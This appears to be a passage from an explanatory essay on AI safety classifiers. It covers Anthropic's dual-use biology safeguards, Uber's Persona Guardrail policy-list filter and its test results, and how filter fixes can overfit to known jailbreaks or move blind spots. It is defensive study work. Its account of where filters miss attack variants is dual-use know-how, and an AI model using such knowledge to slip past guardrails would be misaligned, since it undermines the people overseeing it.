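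The new version still blocks dual-use work, which could serve good or harmful ends. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives virology and toxicology as examples. Here the classifier lacks information about the user. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same question in the same words, and even the whole conversation may not be enough to tell them apart. In cybersecurity, Anthropic partly addressed this by giving selected organisations access to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

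### A list of permitted uses

Anthropic retrains its classifier when the policy changes. Uber avoids this for its customer-facing AI agents by having a language model read the policy each time it checks a message. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which checks both requests and answers against a plain-language list of what the agent may do. When the filter makes an error, staff can revise the list without changing the model. The researchers also tried a fine-tuned classifier, but it did worse on agents that were missing from its training data and on agents whose permitted uses had changed.

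They tested several kinds of policy on 2,000 messages for four agents, which handled office work, Slack, banking and travel. The filter was supposed to pass 1,004 of them and block the other 996, which were either attacks or requests outside the agent's job.

| What the model received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
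| List of permitted uses | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Permitted list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden uses | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden uses has the same weakness as a collection of known misses. The list caught most attacks but few of the out-of-scope messages, because nobody can list everything that a travel agent shouldn't discuss. A list of permitted uses can exclude requests that nobody anticipated. This suits an agent with a narrow job, but a general chatbot has too many legitimate uses to list, and an incomplete list would block many of them.

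Out-of-scope messages are often harmless, so part of the gain comes from keeping agents to their jobs rather than from preventing harm. The researchers labelled the test messages using the same permitted list that the filter enforces, so the scores measure how well the filter follows the list, not whether the list is right.

### Separate errors for discovery and validation

The revision cut wrongly approved messages from 99 to 47 with almost no change in false alarms. However, the researchers wrote it after studying the filter's errors on those same messages. A revision that described the 99 errors one by one could have scored even better without helping the filter classify any new request.

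Uber divides its deployed system's errors into a discovery pool and validation pools. Staff and an automated tool use the discovery pool to propose changes, and the validation pools are used to judge whether a change is good enough. Uber does not split near-duplicates, related conversations or variants from one attack campaign across pools.

For example, suppose there are 100 errors, of which 40 are variants of one attack and 60 are unrelated. A random split puts 20 variants and 30 other errors in each pool. Developers study the discovery pool and add a line to the policy that blocks this one attack. Errors in the validation pool fall from 50 to 30, which looks like a general improvement of 40%. If all 40 variants had gone into the discovery pool with 10 of the other errors, the validation pool would have held 50 unrelated errors. All 50 would have remained, showing that the new line fixed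 only the one attack.

Pal and colleagues checked the improvement by splitting the test messages. The original list wrongly approved 11.0% of the messages it should have blocked in one half, and the revised list wrongly approved 4.8% in the other half. With a split into thirds and a second revision, the figures were 11.5%, 5.1% and 2.7%. This is good evidence that the revisions did more than fit known errors, but each list was tested on different messages, and some parts may have been easier. Running both lists on the second half would have been a fairer test. Only 83% of the messages in the main collection are unique, and many of the attacks came from templates, so similar messages may also have ended up in different parts.

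The labels also need to be independent of the filter's decisions. For live traffic, a stronger model judges each sampled interaction without seeing what the filter decided. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Without the sample of agreements, a harmful message that both passed would never count as an error.

### Whether redesign avoids the same problem

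Developers also redesign classifiers in response to misses, and they can fit the new design too closely to the misses they know about. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier in response to two kinds of attack, and Uber's staff revise lists after reviewing errors. A line in a policy can be as narrow as a training example. In the rapid response experiments, text-matching rules worked far better on the original attacks than on variants.

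Adding missing information has a broader effect than adding a rule. Once a classifier can read the question, it has a chance of catching any attack that hides its meaning there, including attacks nobody has found yet. The red-teamers who tested the exchange classifier were also free to invent new methods, so its lower failure rate was not measured by replaying the two known attacks. The objection that a fix only moves the blind spot is stronger against policy revisions, which may add no information beyond the errors that prompted them.

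A redesign can also move the blind spot. The exchange classifier replaced the output classifier, and it may miss some attacks that the old design would have stopped. Replaying the newer systems' eight failures on the old one would partly test this. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking each new version against separate types of jailbreak.

Developers may overfit even to a separate validation pool after enough attempts, because each time a proposed change fails and they try another, they learn something about the validation errors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to this kind of overfitting, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people.
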